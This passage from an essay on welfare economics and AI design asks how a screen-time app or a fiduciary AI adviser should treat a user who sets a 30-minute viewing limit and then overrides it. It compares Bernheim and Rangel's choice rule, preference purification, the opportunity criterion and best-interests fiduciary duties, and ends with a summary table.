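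But if she makes each choice only 70 per cent of the time, she sometimes picks each option over each of the others, and the rule ranks nothing. A Boltzmann-rational person takes every action occasionally, so the rule could not rank her options either. To use the rule on real data, a developer would first have to decide which choices were slips.

Even without noise, the rule can provide almost no guidance about the distant future. Bernheim and Rangel apply it to a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with perfect foresight. If each step is a day, β is 0.95 and γ is close to 1, the rule ranks one reward above another about a month away only if it is worth more than four times as much. The gap must be this large because the rule counts every possible way of arranging the choice. In some arrangements, she can reach the better reward only by resisting temptations she knows she would give in to, so she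 settles for the worse one. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the rule may be informative only over short horizons.

They therefore allow an analyst to leave out choices in which people misunderstood their options because of a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody concludes from this that they want to be hit. Similarly, if the app plays one video after another and the woman doesn't notice how late it is, an analyst could leave out her evening choice. That would be harder to justify if she had read a message giving the time and the length of her session and still carried on.

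Asking her which of her choices should count is of limited help, because she has to answer at a particular time. Any answer early enough to apply to the evening is given in advance, just as the limit was. Asking her which of her answers should count raises the same problem.

Bernheim and Rangel also consider counting only choices that settle a whole plan at once, and ignoring those made in stages. Under this rule, the best ordinary spending plan is the one the person would choose at the beginning. This nearly matches the long-run criterion if the first period is short. The early choice prevails because people cannot choose what has already happened, so there is no evidence of how their later selves rank the past. This gives the long-run view some support without treating present bias as an error. But ignoring choices made in stages, such as overriding a limit, still needs to be justified.

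### Whether there is a consistent person underneath

Correcting a bias in a person's choices requires knowing what the person would have chosen without it. Infante and colleagues use the term *preference purification* for attempts to reconstruct what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They argue that these attempts assume each person contains a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has shown that such an agent exists.

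In one thought experiment, an ordinary man, Joe, takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but none of his limitations. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. But these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he can take whichever is at the front without breaking any principle of sound reasoning. Joe's choice would then still depend on the layout of the counter even after all his errors were removed.

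The objection also applies to the two-system models of Peysakhovich and of Kleinberg and colleagues, which treat system 2's preferences as the person's own. Infante and colleagues point out that system 2 is thought to have evolved later than system 1, and may mainly help system 1 with difficult problems. If so, there is no obvious reason to expect system 2 to have complete and consistent preferences.

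They accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. They also allow that a two-system model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. The woman with the app is more like this drug user than like Joe, because she goes back to the same limit every morning. The objection is stronger against precise claims about what she wants. If she set a limit of 30 minutes after a bad night and 60 after a good one, she might have no "true" limit for the app to infer.

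*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On this account, purifying someone's preferences means making them fit together, which doesn't require a faultless reasoner inside her. This answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't tell the app which preferences to change, because the woman would be consistent if she stopped either setting the limit or overriding it.

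A different defence starts from the philosopher Daniel Hausman's view that satisfying preferences doesn't constitute well-being, although preferences are often good evidence of it. The app would then have to estimate which of her choices is the better guide to how well her life goes, and it could also take into account how she sleeps and how she feels the next day. Infante and colleagues originally presented Hausman as a defender of purification. In a later reply to him, *On the Econ within* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

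Infante and colleagues also suggest a more modest way to use inconsistent data, which they call *regularisation*. A doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's contradictory answers to an old survey. She can adjust the answers to fit a consistent model and act on it, without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted. A developer could likewise adopt the 30-minute limit as a working rule and be open about having chosen it.

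Their other suggestion is to stop looking for underlying preferences and value people's opportunities instead, as in Sugden's *opportunity criterion*. People who know that their choices vary with the context may still want others to respect those choices. By this standard, the app should offer both the limit and the override.

### An adviser with a duty of loyalty

Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers often have to act for people who can't specify everything they want in advance. The law makes many of them *fiduciaries*, who owe their clients loyalty and care. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) work out how developers could build AI systems that meet the same duties.

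Benthall and Shekman distinguish two legal interpretations of loyalty. An obedient fiduciary follows the client's instructions, while a best-interests fiduciary uses some discretion on the client's behalf. They prefer the best-interests interpretation for AI because users' instructions are incomplete and a system's design can manipulate users. One of their examples is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident.

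They suggest that correcting time inconsistency could be a useful part of an adviser's role, and cite Puaschunder's argument that a data fiduciary may have a duty to do it. Investment advisers already encourage clients to think about the long term. An AI adviser might learn a client's reward function by assuming one level of patience, then make recommendations using the same reward function but a higher level of patience.

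Skalse and Abate's results show a difficulty with this proposal. Behaviour alone may not determine which plan would suit a more patient client, as with the two women at the gym, so the adviser would need to ask the client about her goals or use other evidence.

The law sometimes sets a general standard instead. Trustees in many American states must invest as a prudent investor would, regardless of their clients' quirks. Benthall and Shekman imagine a similar "prudent user rule" for social media, under which a court could find a company negligent for treating engagement as a measure of its users' interests. Such a rule would be easier to apply than a model of each person's preferences, but it could ignore real differences between users, such as the different limits that a night-shift worker and a schoolchild might need.

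Many people will find this paternalistic. Hausman and Welch, whose argument Infante and colleagues discuss, distinguish between persuading someone with reasons and exploiting flaws in how she makes decisions. They think the latter reduces her control over her own choices, even when it benefits her. By this standard, the app may remind the woman that she wanted to stop, but it shouldn't hide the override button in a menu. Infante and colleagues reply that this again assumes an inner self that responds only to reasons. Still, the two methods differ in practice, because a reminder leaves her able to disagree and override the app, which she can't do if she never finds the button.

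The risk of paternalism also depends on how sure the adviser is. If the harm to the woman from a late night is really 3 instead of 8, continuing to watch is worth 3 to her even on the long-run view, and an adviser that keeps her from it is wrong. Bernheim and Rangel would let a planner use substitutes for someone's choices only when nearly all of that person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia or very young children. Nothing suggests that the woman with the app is in this position.

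### What each position would do at the time limit

The table applies each position to the woman when her 30 minutes are up and she reaches for the override.

| Position | Is she better off stopping? | What the app does |
|---|---|---|
| Average all her choices | No, if it records more evening choices than morning ones | Drops the limit and plays the next video |
| Long-run view | Yes, by 2 | Makes the limit hard to override |
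| Equal standing | Neither outcome is better | Keeps the limit and the override equally easy to use |
| Bernheim and Rangel, counting every choice | Unranked | Gets no guidance from the rule |
| Bernheim and Rangel, leaving out misinformed choices | Yes, if she overrides it only when she hasn't noticed the time; otherwise unranked | Tells her the time, then does as she asks |
| Opportunity criterion | Does not arise | Offers both the limit and the override |
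| Best-interests fiduciary | Depends on her goals and circumstances | Advises her, gives its reasons and lets her decide, unless the law sets a standard |

The app could tell her the time under any of these positions except perhaps averaging, which gives it no reason to. The sharpest disagreement is about how much effort an override should take.

A developer might look for a compromise, such as an override that takes effect after ten minutes. If ten minutes is long enough for her to treat the videos as a future pleasure, continuing to watch is again worth −1.4 to her, and she won't ask for the override. A supporter of the long-run view would welcome this. Someone who gives the evening choice equal standing would object that the delay has replaced that choice with another one made in advance. The app could let her choose the length of the delay, but it would have to ask her either in the morning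 or in the evening, and she would probably give different answers.
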